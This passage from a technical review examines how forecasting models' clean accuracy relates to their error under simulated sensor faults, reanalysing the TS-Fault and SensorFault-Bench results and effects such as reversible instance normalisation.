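**Error increase.** The simplest alternative is G itself. It gives equal scores to two models whose errors rise by the same amount, whatever their clean errors. Like degradation, though, it gives a perfect score to a forecaster that ignores its input. G can also correlate spuriously with clean error, because it equals MSE_p − MSE_c. If fault-time error were unrelated to clean error, G would fall as clean error rose. This hardly matters in TS-Fault, where most error increases are many times larger than the clean errors,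 but it can matter when faults are mild.

**Corruption error.** Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 benchmark of damaged images, ImageNet-C, uses a fixed reference model. As Windmann and colleagues describe it, the corruption error is a model's error on one type of damage divided by the reference model's error on the same type. The relative version does the same with error increases:

relative corruption error = G of the model / G of the reference model

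The corruption error uses the same denominator for every model, so a model can't improve its score by having a worse clean error. Within one type of fault, it ranks models in the same order as their fault-time errors. The division is meant to put easy and hard faults on a similar scale before averaging over them.

However, the result depends on the reference. If the reference model handles one fault well, every other model looks bad at it. The relative version also becomes unstable when the reference barely degrades, because the denominator is close to zero. When Windmann and colleagues used the seasonal naive forecaster as the reference, the fault that looked worst for a model relative to that reference was the one with its highest degradation in only a minority of cases.

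In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) define **effective robustness** as how much better a model does on changed data than its clean score predicts. They start with two hypothetical classifiers. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on changed images, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on changed images, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. Its error rate rises from 10% to 24%, a ratio of 2.4, while the first classifier's rises from 20% to 25%, a ratio of 1.25.

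To separate accuracy from robustness, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on changed data from accuracy on standard data. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the curve:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy on changed data. An ordinary model scores about zero. A positive score means that the model does better than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy.

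But a positive score doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers that had been trained to resist adversarial attacks. The test used groups of similar, neighbouring video frames and counted the worst prediction in each group. On one dataset the classifiers beat the curve by 6.7 percentage points on average. Yet among ResNet-50 models, attack-resistant training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by an average of 8.5 points. The models had lost so much clean accuracy that the curve predicted much lower accuracy on the changed frames, and they beat that prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on changed data with the special training minus accuracy without it.

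Windmann and colleagues adapted effective robustness to forecasting. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of clean error to the logarithm of mean fault-time error over the eight scenarios. A positive score means a model has less fault-time error than the line predicts. They call the fit fragile because it uses only seven models per dataset, so a single unusual model can move the line.

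The alternatives also give conflicting rankings for the Traffic pair. In the table, both corruption errors use the seasonal naive forecaster as the reference, and effective robustness uses the mean over all eight scenarios instead of MissingData alone.

| Measure | PatchTST | Seasonal naive | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error increase | 0.306 | 0.267 | Seasonal naive |
| Corruption error | 0.49 | 1.00 | PatchTST |
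| Relative corruption error | 1.15 | 1.00 | Seasonal naive |
| Effective robustness | −0.034 | −0.062 | PatchTST |

Even in the last row, the comparison depends on whether we use differences or ratios. Both models have more error than the line predicts. The naive forecaster's excess is larger in absolute terms, but PatchTST's is larger as a percentage, about 6% against 5%.

### Evidence from image classification

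Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence that accuracy on clean data carries over to changed data. The main studies date from 2020 and 2021, so their models are old, but they compared far more models than any forecasting benchmark has. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers trained for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For models without special robustness training, standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set.

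In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this to more datasets and more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracy on changed data against standard accuracy, rescaled both axes, and measured how well a straight line fitted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the line explained 99.0% of the variation among 790 models when artificial fog was added to the images, and 94.0% among 519 models when the brightness was altered. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom away from it.

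These results are consistent with a negative correlation between clean error and degradation. If a fault adds exactly 0.10 to every model's error, the rank correlation is 1 between clean and fault-time errors and −1 between clean error and degradation. The best model on clean data is still the best under the fault, but it has the worst degradation ratio.

Miller and colleagues found several exceptions to the straight line, including Gaussian noise, the same kind of disturbance as in the Noise scenario for sensors. Another exception involved tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained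 from scratch, so a trend fitted to one group can give wrong predictions for the other. The same could happen with forecasters if a comparison mixes foundation models with models trained for the task.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, predicted robustness to natural changes only weakly at best. A forecaster's score on simulated sensor faults, whether a ratio or an absolute error, may likewise only weakly predict its performance under real faults.

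## Why an accurate model can be sensitive to faults

A clean test measures how far a model's forecasts are from the actual values, but not how far the forecasts would move if the input changed. Models with similar clean errors can differ greatly in their sensitivity to such changes, and training for low clean error sometimes makes a model more sensitive.

### How a shifted forecast becomes error

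Let X be the intact input, X′ the same input with a fault, Y the actual value and f the model. The fault moves the forecast by d = f(X′) − f(X), so the forecast's error changes from f(X) − Y to f(X) − Y + d. Squaring both and averaging over windows and random faults gives

MSE_p − MSE_c = E[d²] + 2E[(f(X) − Y)d]

where E stands for the average. The left side is the error increase G.

E[d²] is the mean squared shift. It depends only on the model and its inputs, so a tester can measure it by running the model on the clean and faulty inputs, without knowing the true future values. Zhao and colleagues use a similar quantity to decide where in the input to place a fault. They hide one stretch of the input at a time and record how far a reference model's forecast moves.

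The other term depends on whether the shift adds to the model's existing errors or offsets them. If a forecast is 0.3 too high and the fault lowers it by 0.2, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01. Faults unrelated to the outcome can offset errors on average only if the clean errors are partly predictable from the clean input. If a forecaster made the best possible use of that input, its errors would not be predictable from it, so any such fault that moved its forecasts would raise its mean squared error by exactly E[d²].

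A fault sometimes slightly reduces a real model's error. Zhao and colleagues found a median error change of −1% for ARIMA, a classical statistical model, when they inserted a brief, mistimed disturbance. But the possible reduction is limited, because the second term can't exceed 2√(MSE_c × E[d²]) in size. With a clean error of 0.01 and a mean squared shift of 1, that term lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the error rises by at least 0.8.

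### Weights in a linear model

A linear model computes its forecast as a constant plus a weighted sum of the readings, Σ wᵢxᵢ. If independent noise with mean 0 and variance s² hits some of the readings, the error increase is

G = s² Σ wᵢ²

where the sum runs over the affected readings. The second term disappears because the noise is unrelated to the clean error.

An offset of c on the same readings gives a mean squared shift of c²(Σ wᵢ)². If a model averages ten readings with a weight of 0.1 on each, noise adds only 0.1s² to the mean squared error, because the random errors partly cancel. An offset adds the full c² if the clean errors average zero.

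Neither sum appears in the clean error. Training on clean data therefore accepts large weights whenever they help on clean data, even slightly.

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a variance of 0.01 for sensor A and 0.09 for sensor B. Weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B minimize the clean error, with a mean squared error of 0.9² × 0.01 + 0.1² × 0.09 = 0.009. Equal weights give 0.025.

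| | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Offset of 1 on sensor A | 0.819 | 0.275 |
| Offset of 1 on sensor B | 0.019 | 0.275 |
| Offset of 1 on both | 1.009 | 1.025 |

An offset on A, the better sensor, reverses the order once it exceeds about 0.17, which is less than twice that sensor's typical error. If an offset of 1 is equally likely to hit either sensor, equal weights still have the lower average error, 0.275 against 0.419. A fault that shifts both sensors by the same amount leaves the order unchanged, because both sets of weights add up to 1.

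In this example, reducing the model's sensitivity to sensor A also reduces its accuracy on clean data. The training correctly finds the best weights for sensors that work as they did in the training data.

### Recent readings and other channels

The latest readings are often the most informative, so an accurate model may give them large weights. The table shows three rules for forecasting the next hour of a series that rises by exactly 0.1 per hour. In the last column, the readings have added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

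| Rule | Clean error | Sum of squared weights | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the line through the last two readings | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Repeat the last reading | 0.01 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Average the last ten readings | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The rule that is perfect on clean data becomes the worst of the three because it doubles the latest reading and subtracts the one before, which magnifies the noise. Noise adds the least error to averaging, but averaging forecasts clean data so poorly that it is never the most accurate rule here.

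Oil temperature in the ETTh1 transformer data also changes slowly. In the six-hour task, repeating the last reading gave a clean error of 0.021, and the best trained models only reduced it to 0.018. Much of the useful information is evidently in the latest reading, so an accurate model can hardly avoid using it. More accurate models are not always more sensitive, though. In their worst scenarios, the errors of the trained models and Chronos-2 rose by 0.091 to 0.100, while the error from repeating the last reading rose by 0.139. These models may have averaged over more readings, but Windmann and colleagues did not measure how much weight each reading had.

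Other channels can reduce or increase a model's sensitivity to a fault. A model that spreads small weights over many sensors loses little when one of them fails, but a model that uses one sensor to cancel the errors of another can lose more. Suppose that the errors of sensors A and B in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the sun warms both thermometers. The best weights are then 1.37 for A and −0.37 for B, which reduce the clean error from 0.01 for sensor A alone to 0.0037. But an offset of 1 on A now adds 1.88 to the error, compared with 1 when the model uses A alone.

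There is little evidence that this happens on a large scale in real forecasters. One fault in TS-Fault tests it fairly directly. Zhao and colleagues add a shared event to a group of channels and falsify the timing, strength or direction of each channel's response, so that each channel looks plausible but the relations between them are wrong. This raised the median error by at most 3% for each of the 21 models.

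A fault that spreads from one sensor to others did far more damage, but it also corrupts the readings of the channels that the models have to forecast. The naive forecaster, which predicts each channel from that channel alone, had a median error increase of about 2,100% under this fault, so reliance on other channels can't be the main reason for the damage.

### Normalising each window

The clearest example of a design choice that lowers clean error and raises error under faults is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN). For one channel, it works as follows:

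1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the readings in the input window.
2. Replace each reading x by (x − μ)/σ.
3. Run the model on these normalised readings.
4. Multiply the output by σ and add μ.

The model usually also applies a learned scale and offset before forecasting and reverses them afterwards, as defined in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024).

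RevIN is meant for series whose level or spread changes after training. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) points out that a mean and standard deviation from the training set no longer fit such a series, while those of the current window do. *NoRIN* (2026) calls RevIN a near-universal component of modern forecasters and lists the transformers PatchTST and iTransformer, as well as linear models, among those that use it.

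If a sensor reads too high by c throughout the window, RevIN's μ rises by c and σ stays the same. The normalised readings don't change, so the forecast for that channel rises by exactly c. Similarly, a gain error that halves every reading halves the forecast. RevIN treats a change of level as real, which is right for a windier season but wrong for a badly calibrated sensor. Without RevIN, a model can learn to pull unusual levels back towards the training average.

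When a channel serves only as an input, RevIN's normalisation removes a constant offset and does not add it back to any output. A turbine model with RevIN would therefore not be affected by a constant offset in a thermometer, but it would pass an offset in past power readings into the power forecast.

A fault in only part of the window also changes the values the model receives for the healthy readings. In a 96-hour window with a standard deviation of 1, a spike of 7.5 added to one average reading raises σ to about 1.26. The other readings shrink by a fifth before they reach the model, and step 4 stretches the output by 26%. These two changes cancel in a linear model with no constant term, but generally not in other models. If a sensor freezes for nearly the whole window, σ is almost 0, and the forecast is practically a flat line at the frozen value.

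Windmann and colleagues added RevIN to DLinear, the GRU, ModernTCN and TSMixer, but not to PatchTST, which already normalises each window. The table shows the average change in each measure.

| Dataset | Clean error | Worst-scenario degradation | Worst-scenario fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | +0.005 | +0.053 | +0.025 |
| Penmanshiel turbine | −0.001 | +0.110 | +0.037 |
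| ETTh1 | −0.045 | +0.124 | +0.010 |
| Traffic | −0.063 | +0.267 | +0.071 |

The problem for model choice is clearest on the Traffic dataset. In each of three training runs, RevIN lowered the clean error of all four models but raised their worst-scenario fault-time error. Choosing between the versions with and without RevIN by clean error would therefore have selected the one with the higher worst-scenario error in all 12 comparisons.

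The results on ETTh1 are less uniform. RevIN cut the GRU's clean error there from 0.664 to 0.523. The GRU's degradation rose by 0.209, but its worst-scenario error fell by 0.040, so RevIN improved its accuracy with and without faults. RevIN's effect also depends on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, RevIN still increased average degradation on Traffic by 0.128, but average worst-scenario error barely changed (−0.002).

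RevIN raised average degradation under both Drift and StuckSensor on all four datasets. This fits the explanation that faults distort the window's mean and standard deviation, but Windmann and colleagues say their comparison does not isolate this mechanism. RevIN's definition implies that an offset passes through it, but it is unknown how much of the measured increase comes from such effects.

Fu and Yang (2025) report a more extreme result in *Noise or Signal?*, where they tested DLinear on electricity-load data that already contained outliers. At a horizon of 96 steps, its MSE was 13.3 without RevIN and 104.0 with it. Replacing RevIN's mean and standard deviation with the median and a median-based measure of spread reduced the MSE to 12.9. RevIN raised the mean absolute error only from 0.40 to 0.78, so a few very large errors probably account for most of the increase in MSE.

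These errors are oddly large, however. With the same input length and horizon, the results of Zhao and colleagues imply a clean error of about 0.13 for DLinear on an electricity dataset of the same name, roughly a hundredth of the figure without RevIN. The way Fu and Yang prepared the data may therefore partly explain the size of the failure.

The median is not a complete solution either. Fu and Yang point out that a sudden jump may be the start of a real change, which a statistic that ignores outliers will be slow to reflect.

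### Limited outputs in recurrent networks

The GRU and LSTM were exceptionally stable in TS-Fault. Zhao and colleagues raised the difficulty of their faults in five levels and averaged the error over all datasets and fault types:

| Model | Error at the mildest level | Error at the most severe level |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TCN, a convolutional network | 1.29 | 10.5 |
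| DLinear | 6.18 | 145.0 |

An MSE of 145 means forecasts are typically off by about 12 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks weaken a fault's effect by smoothing their internal state over time, but they did not test this by changing the networks.

A simpler possibility is that these networks can't produce such extreme forecasts. A GRU updates each value of its state by mixing the old value with a new one from the tanh function, which always lies between −1 and 1. Tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(10) is almost exactly 1, so beyond a certain point a larger fault makes hardly any difference. The output of an LSTM unit has the same limits. If the forecast is a weighted sum of these values, as is usual, it has a fixed maximum and minimum whatever the sensor readings are. In a linear model, by contrast, a fault ten times as large moves the forecast ten times as far.

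Such a limit would explain the flat errors better than smoothing does. Smoothing could reduce the effect of each fault by some factor, but the error would still grow with the size of the fault. However, the limit also prevents correct forecasts of real extremes beyond that range.

An experiment on the turbine data also suggests that smoothing isn't the whole explanation. Adding RevIN to the GRU barely changed its clean error, which went from 0.346 to 0.347, but raised its worst-scenario degradation from 1.064 to 1.445. The GRU had been the most stable of the seven models, but with RevIN it was less stable than any of them were without it. Two further training runs showed a similar increase. RevIN keeps the recurrent state but rescales the input and output, which removes the fixed limit on the forecast. Most faults in SensorFault-Bench are too mild for that limit to matter much, so the larger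 effect may be that RevIN passes changes in the input's level straight into the forecast.

Recurrent networks are not stable in every setting. On Traffic, the GRU's degradation was 1.284, higher than DLinear's 1.177.

### Foundation models and stuck sensors

Chronos-2, the zero-shot foundation model in SensorFault-Bench, had the highest degradation of the seven models on ETTh1 and Traffic. Its weakness was limited to certain faults. The table gives its highest degradation within each group.

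| Faults | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values (Drift, Attenuation, Noise, Spike) | 1.146 | 1.117 |
| Wrong timing (TimeStretch, TimeCompress) | 1.181 | 1.317 |
| Lost readings (StuckSensor, MissingData) | 1.448 | 1.911 |

StuckSensor was the worst scenario on both datasets. A stuck sensor and a quiet process can produce the same flat record. Windmann and colleagues think that telling them apart may be harder for Chronos-2 because it has no training on the task. A model trained on Traffic has more than a year of examples in which road occupancy rises and falls every day, so it could learn that a long flat stretch seldom means a flat future. Chronos-2 must infer this from the input window. Windmann and colleagues call this explanation plausible but unproven, and suggest giving Chronos-2 a mask that marks the faulty readings to see whether its forecasts recover.

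Zhao and colleagues propose a different explanation for the fragility of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, the three foundation models in TS-Fault. They argue that pretraining strongly biases these models toward regular cycles, smooth changes and channels that move together, which helps on clean data but causes errors when a fault changes the patterns in the input. They did not test this explanation separately either.

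One explanation is that the models rely too much on the current window, and the other is that they rely too much on pretraining. The average errors in TS-Fault fit the first somewhat better. A model that kept forecasting patterns from pretraining regardless of its input would have a fairly steady error. But the three foundation models had average errors of 153 to 166 under faults, higher than the 130 of the naive forecaster, which copies the last faulty reading. One of the faults adds a false trend to the input, and the foundation models may have continued that trend in their forecasts. Confirming this would require plots of the individual forecasts, because the averages combine many faults.

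### Equal on clean data, different under faults

In the two-sensor example, clean data favoured one set of weights. Now suppose that two sensors agreed perfectly throughout the training period. Any weights that add up to 1 then give the same forecasts on clean data, but an offset of 1 on the first sensor has very different effects:

| Weights | Added error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 |
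| 2 and −1 | 4 |

A clean test can't distinguish between these models, so which one you get depends on details of the training procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained models repeatedly, changing only details that hardly affect this performance, such as the random seed (which sets the initial weights and other random steps). In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models that did about equally well on ordinary test data behaved differently on stress tests.

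With underspecification, the weakness varies between models trained in the same way, and a more robust model may be available without losing clean accuracy. If clean accuracy and robustness were in conflict, these models should all share the weakness, and removing it would lower clean accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues note that requiring the desired behaviour need not reduce ordinary test performance.

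PatchTST on the Beijing air-quality data is one forecasting example. Windmann and colleagues repeated their usual hyperparameter search and training with three random seeds.

| Seed | Clean error | Worst-scenario fault-time error | Worst-scenario degradation | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.338 | 0.465 | 1.376 | Noise |
| 1001 | 0.333 | 1.154 | 3.460 | Spike |
| 1002 | 0.330 | 0.445 | 1.347 | Noise |

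The clean error varied by only 0.008, but the degradation varied by 2.113. This case is unusual, since degradation varied by no more than 0.118 for 18 of the 20 combinations of trained model and dataset.

The 14 PatchTST versions from the previous section all come from seed 1001. Windmann and colleagues picked them because their clean validation error was within 3% of the best. The versions fall into two groups. One group has four versions, which combined an embedding width of 128 (the number of values the model uses to represent each piece of the series) with a learning rate of 0.001 (the step size in training).

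| | Width 128 and learning rate 0.001 | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of versions | 4 | 10 |
| Average clean error | 0.340 | 0.336 |
| Average degradation | 2.388 | 1.332 |
| Worst-scenario fault-time error | 0.586 to 1.154 | 0.436 to 0.468 |
| Worst scenario | Spike | Noise |

Neither setting seems harmful alone. A version with width 128 and a lower learning rate had a degradation of 1.358, and two with the same learning rate but a width of 16 had 1.395 and 1.321. But other settings also varied between versions, so the comparison doesn't prove that this combination caused the sensitivity. PatchTST's built-in window normalisation can't explain the difference alone, because every version has it.

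The most sensitive version reacted strongly to isolated readings. Its error rose by 0.821 in the Spike scenario, which changes one hour in each affected channel. If a forecaster repeated the last reading, its error would rise by only about 0.075 in the same scenario, because the spike seldom falls on the latest hour.

This version also had the lowest clean validation error of the 14, so the usual selection rule picked it. The runner-up's validation error was 0.72% higher. On the test data, choosing the runner-up would have raised the clean error from 0.333 to 0.342 and lowered the worst-scenario fault-time error from 1.154 to 0.456.

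## Rankings of 21 models in TS-Fault

TS-Fault covers three times as many models as SensorFault-Bench and uses much larger faults. Zhao and colleagues conclude from its results that models with higher clean accuracy tend to be less robust. This is true when robustness is measured by relative degradation, but their published averages show almost no relation between clean error and error under faults.

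### Design of the benchmark

The 21 models are four classical methods (two naive forecasters, ARIMA and exponential smoothing), three linear or lightweight models, three recurrent or convolutional networks, eight recent networks, including transformers, and three zero-shot foundation models. Each model receives 336 past readings of every channel and forecasts the next 96.

Four of the six datasets come from electricity transformers and have seven channels each. ETTh1 and ETTh2 have hourly readings, while ETTm1 and ETTm2 have readings every 15 minutes. The other two are Electricity, which has hourly load readings for 321 channels, and Weather, which has readings every ten minutes for 21 channels.

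Zhao and colleagues define four *fault modes*, each at five levels of difficulty. With six datasets, this makes 120 configurations. Each configuration has 20 pairs of windows, and each pair has one intact window and one faulted window. They compare the model's forecasts from both windows with the same intact future.

The faults do not fall at random places in the input. For each candidate stretch W of the window, Zhao and colleagues compute a score

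S(W) = λ₁S_cp + λ₂S_per + λ₃S_var + λ₄S_pred

and draw the location from the highest-scoring stretches. The four parts measure

- whether the trend, spread or cycle changes within the stretch (S_cp),
- how close the stretch is to a peak or trough of the main cycle (S_per),
- how much short-term variation it contains (S_var),
- how far a reference model's forecast moves when the stretch is hidden (S_pred).

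The weights λ differ between fault modes. TS-Fault places faults at unfavourable moments, which makes the test harder than one with random positions, so the resulting errors don't estimate the average damage from faults in service.

### The four fault modes

A **time-warped shock** is a short false event in one channel that is also recorded at the wrong time. Zhao and colleagues first add an event of shape a and size α, and then read the result at distorted times φ(t):

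x̃(t) = x(t) + α·a(t), then x′(t) = x̃(φ(t))

Suppose a channel reads 20 every hour. An event with α = 8 and the shape 1, 0.5, 0.25 starts in the third hour and changes the record to 20, 20, 28, 24, 22, 20. If a buffer then delays the readings by an hour, the model receives 20, 20, 20, 28, 24, 22. Other versions stretch or compress the event instead of shifting it.

The **dependency fracture** adds one event u to several closely related channels but falsifies how they respond to it. From nearby data, Zhao and colleagues estimate the usual strength g and delay τ of channel j's response to a leading channel. They then change both:

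x′ⱼ(t) = xⱼ(t) + (g + Δg)·u(t − τ − Δτ)

If channel j normally follows the leading channel by one hour and rises half as much, an event of 4 units should raise it by 2. With Δg = −1 and Δτ = 2, it instead falls by 2 after three hours.

In the **regime change with missing data**, the input appears to come from a process that has changed. Zhao and colleagues split a series into a trend T, a cycle and a remainder. After a switch at time τ, they give the trend a new slope and level,

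T̃(t) = T(t) + Δβ·(t − τ) + Δb

and also change the size and timing of the cycle and the spread of the remainder. A smooth transition joins the old series to the new one. Runs of readings then go missing, most often around the switch, and the model receives filler values in their place.

Suppose a load is steady at 100 MW and a sensor fault adds a false slope of 2 MW per hour over the last 24 hours of the input. The last reading is then 148 MW, but the true load stays at 100 MW. A model that repeats the last reading is wrong by 48 MW, while one that extends the false slope is wrong by 240 MW at the end of a 96-hour forecast.

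A **cascading sensor failure** starts with a drifting, saturated, coarsely rounded or stuck sensor. Its error e then spreads to channels that depend on it. With one faulty sensor, channel j shifts by

ζⱼ(t) = γ Σ k(ℓ)·e(t − Δ − ℓ)

where γ is the strength of the link, Δ is the delay, and the weights k(ℓ) fall with the lag ℓ and add up to 1. If a sensor suddenly reads 4°C too high, with γ = 0.5, a delay of two hours and weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the dependent channel is off by 1.14°C after two hours, 1.71°C after three and 2°C from then on. The larger this shift, the more often the dependent channel also loses readings.

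### Published results

Zhao and colleagues rank the models by mean clean error and by median relative degradation over the configurations. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.544 (p = 0.011). Without the three foundation models it is −0.509 (p = 0.031), so those models alone don't explain the negative correlation. iTransformer ranks third on clean data but last in robustness.

Some fault modes increase error far more than others. In the table, a tenfold increase means a model's error in one configuration was at least ten times its clean error. Each mode has 625 combinations of model, dataset and level, excluding those for ARIMA on Electricity because ARIMA was too slow to fit there.

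| Fault mode | Median rise in error | Tenfold increases | Correlation of clean and faulted ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 3.7% | 0 | 0.925 |
| Dependency fracture | 0.1% | 0 | 0.952 |
| Regime change with missing data | about 18,000% | 537 | 0.032 |
| Cascading sensor failure | about 1,400% | 347 | 0.055 |

All 884 tenfold increases come from regime changes and cascades. TimesFM, a foundation model, has the most, with 53 out of a possible 60. TCN, a convolutional network, has 17.

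Average error hardly changed under faults for the LSTM and the GRU, probably because their outputs are limited. The LSTM's rose from 0.733 to 0.780 and the GRU's from 0.680 to 0.775. Every other model except TCN had an average error above 20 during faults.

Zhao and colleagues argue from these results that clean error is a sound way to choose a model if the expected faults resemble those in the first two rows of the table. They warn that choosing by clean rank can be worse than choosing at random when regime changes or cascades dominate.

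### The same models ranked by absolute error

The correlation of −0.544 uses relative degradation, which is divided by clean error and so tends to correlate negatively with it. Ranking the same 21 models by their published mean fault-time error instead gives a correlation with clean rank of +0.05, which is no sign of a reversed order. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.5, so a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

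| Model | Clean error | Clean rank | Rank by relative degradation | Fault-time error | Rank by fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 1 | 7 | 21.6 | 4 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 2 | 18 | 162.7 | 20 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 3 | 21 | 83.2 | 11 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 7 | 20 | 66.9 | 9 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 11 | 17 | 165.6 | 21 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 12 | 3 | 0.775 | 1 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 13 | 10 | 153.1 | 19 |
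| LSTM | 0.733 | 14 | 2 | 0.780 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 16 | 1 | 7.39 | 3 |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 20 | 5 | 24.3 | 6 |
| Naive | 1.238 | 21 | 4 | 129.5 | 18 |

The rankings by relative degradation and by fault-time error differ widely for some models. The naive forecaster ranks fourth by relative degradation, although its fault-time error is 129.5. TCN ranks first by that measure, with an error nearly ten times the GRU's.

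Part of the reason is that the ranking uses the median over all configurations. Half of them use time-warped shocks or dependency fractures, which barely change the error, and the other half use faults that usually multiply it. The median therefore depends mostly on the worst results under mild faults and the best results under severe ones, and hardly at all on how bad the severe cases get. This keeps a few extreme configurations from dominating the ranking, but it also hides most of the large errors.

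The correlations for the separate fault modes must come from a different measure than the headline correlation. Zhao and colleagues say they rank robustness by median relative degradation, both overall and per mode. Yet ranking the models by their published median degradation under time-warped shocks gives a correlation of about −0.65 with clean rank, not the published +0.925. The same method gives −0.32 for regime changes, not +0.032, and −0.30 for cascades, not +0.055. The published values fit a ranking by fault-time error. Without the foundation models, Zhao and colleagues report 0.21 for regime changes and 0.19 for cascades, and ranking the remaining 18 models by mean fault-time error over all modes gives a similar 0.22.

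The headline and per-mode results are therefore not comparable. Clean error correlates negatively with relative degradation overall and in the three modes where the published figures are precise enough to rank the models. Its correlation with fault-time error is strongly positive under mild faults and close to zero under severe ones. The negative correlation is strongest under time-warped shocks, where no model's median error rises by more than 18%. The more accurate models degrade by a few per cent more than the others in that mode but remain more accurate.

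The near-zero overall correlation also depends on which models the benchmark includes. The three foundation models rank far lower under faults than on clean data, while LSTM, GRU and TCN rank far higher. Among the other 15 models, the correlation between clean and fault-time error is about +0.41. Fifteen models are too few to establish a relation, and leaving out groups after seeing the results is not a fair test. But the higher correlation suggests that much of the disagreement between the clean and fault-time rankings comes from differences between types of model.

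### What a user would have chosen

A user chooses one model, usually for one dataset, so the top of the ranking matters more than the correlation. Dividing the published fault-time errors by the degradation ratios gives the clean errors for each dataset. N-BEATS has the lowest clean error and the fourth-lowest fault-time error on all four transformer datasets. On both Electricity and Weather, TimesFM has the lowest clean error but the second-highest fault-time error.

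Choosing by clean error would thus have worked fairly well on four datasets and very badly on two. N-BEATS, which has the lowest clean error, has an average fault-time error of 21.6 across all six datasets, while a model picked at random from the 21 would have an expected error of about 79. The warning that clean rank can be worse than chance applies to TimesFM, which averages 162.7, but not to N-BEATS.

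TimesFM's clean result on Weather may not be fair. *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) leaves TimesFM out of its own Weather comparison because the model's pretraining included Weather data. In TS-Fault, TimesFM's clean error on Weather is about 0.30, against about 0.82 for Chronos and 0.81 for Moirai. Without Weather, TimesFM would fall from second to about eighth in the clean ranking. Any such advantage disappears under faults, where the three models' Weather errors are nearly equal, at 43 to 45.

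Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the clean series in pretraining, but point out that a model that has memorised a clean series has still not seen the faulted version. This protects the errors measured during faults, but memorisation can still distort the clean ranking they are compared with.

TS-Fault also overstates the accuracy of foundation models when its summary says they have the highest clean accuracy. By mean squared error, only TimesFM is near the top, while Chronos ranks 11th and Moirai 13th. By mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses, TimesFM is first, Chronos fifth and Moirai 11th. The finding that all three are fragile is better supported, because they have the three highest errors under faults. But this doesn't show that their accuracy makes them fragile, since Chronos and Moirai are about average on clean data by mean squared error.

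The clean errors in TS-Fault also differ from those on the usual leaderboards. On ETTh2, the three foundation models have clean errors of 0.93 to 1.00. *Towards a General Time Series Forecasting Model with Unified Representation* (2024) reports 0.303 to 0.311 for them at the same horizon on the standard test set. Different model versions or input lengths could explain some of this gap, but its threefold size suggests that the TS-Fault windows are unusually hard. The clean ranking in TS-Fault is therefore not a substitute for a leaderboard ranking.

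### Mild faults and extreme ones

The rankings were almost certain to hold under time-warped shocks and dependency fractures, because these faults change a model's median error by at most 18%, while the largest clean error among the 21 models is 2.8 times the smallest. Raising each model's clean error by its median percentage increase under time-warped shocks gives a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original order. The correlation is high because the faults were too weak to reorder the models, so it doesn't show that clean error predicts performance under stronger faults of the same kind.

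Regime changes and cascades are at the other extreme. The naive forecaster's error gives a rough idea of their size, because its forecast depends only on the last reading. Averaged over all four modes, its error is 12.2 at the mildest level and 283.6 at the most severe. Nearly all the increase comes from regime changes and cascades, so in those two modes the last reading must be off by about 5 standard deviations at the mildest level and 24 at the most severe. For a thermometer whose readings normally have a standard deviation of 8°C, these are errors of about 40°C and 190°C. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues use offsets of at most 0.75 standard deviations and brief spikes of at most 7.5.

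Most of the ranking compares how badly models fail. Nineteen of the 21 models have a fault-time error above 7, so an operator who expected these faults would do better to forecast the training mean every time, which gives an error near 1.

The five difficulty levels don't include faults mild enough to show where the clean ranking breaks down. Errors grow with difficulty in every fault mode, as Zhao and colleagues intended. Yet even at the mildest level, the correlation between clean rank and fault-time error, averaged over the four modes, is only about 0.06. As fault severity approaches zero, the correlation must approach 1, so the ranking breaks down at some severity below the mildest regime changes and cascades that the benchmark tests.

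### A changed process with an unchanged future

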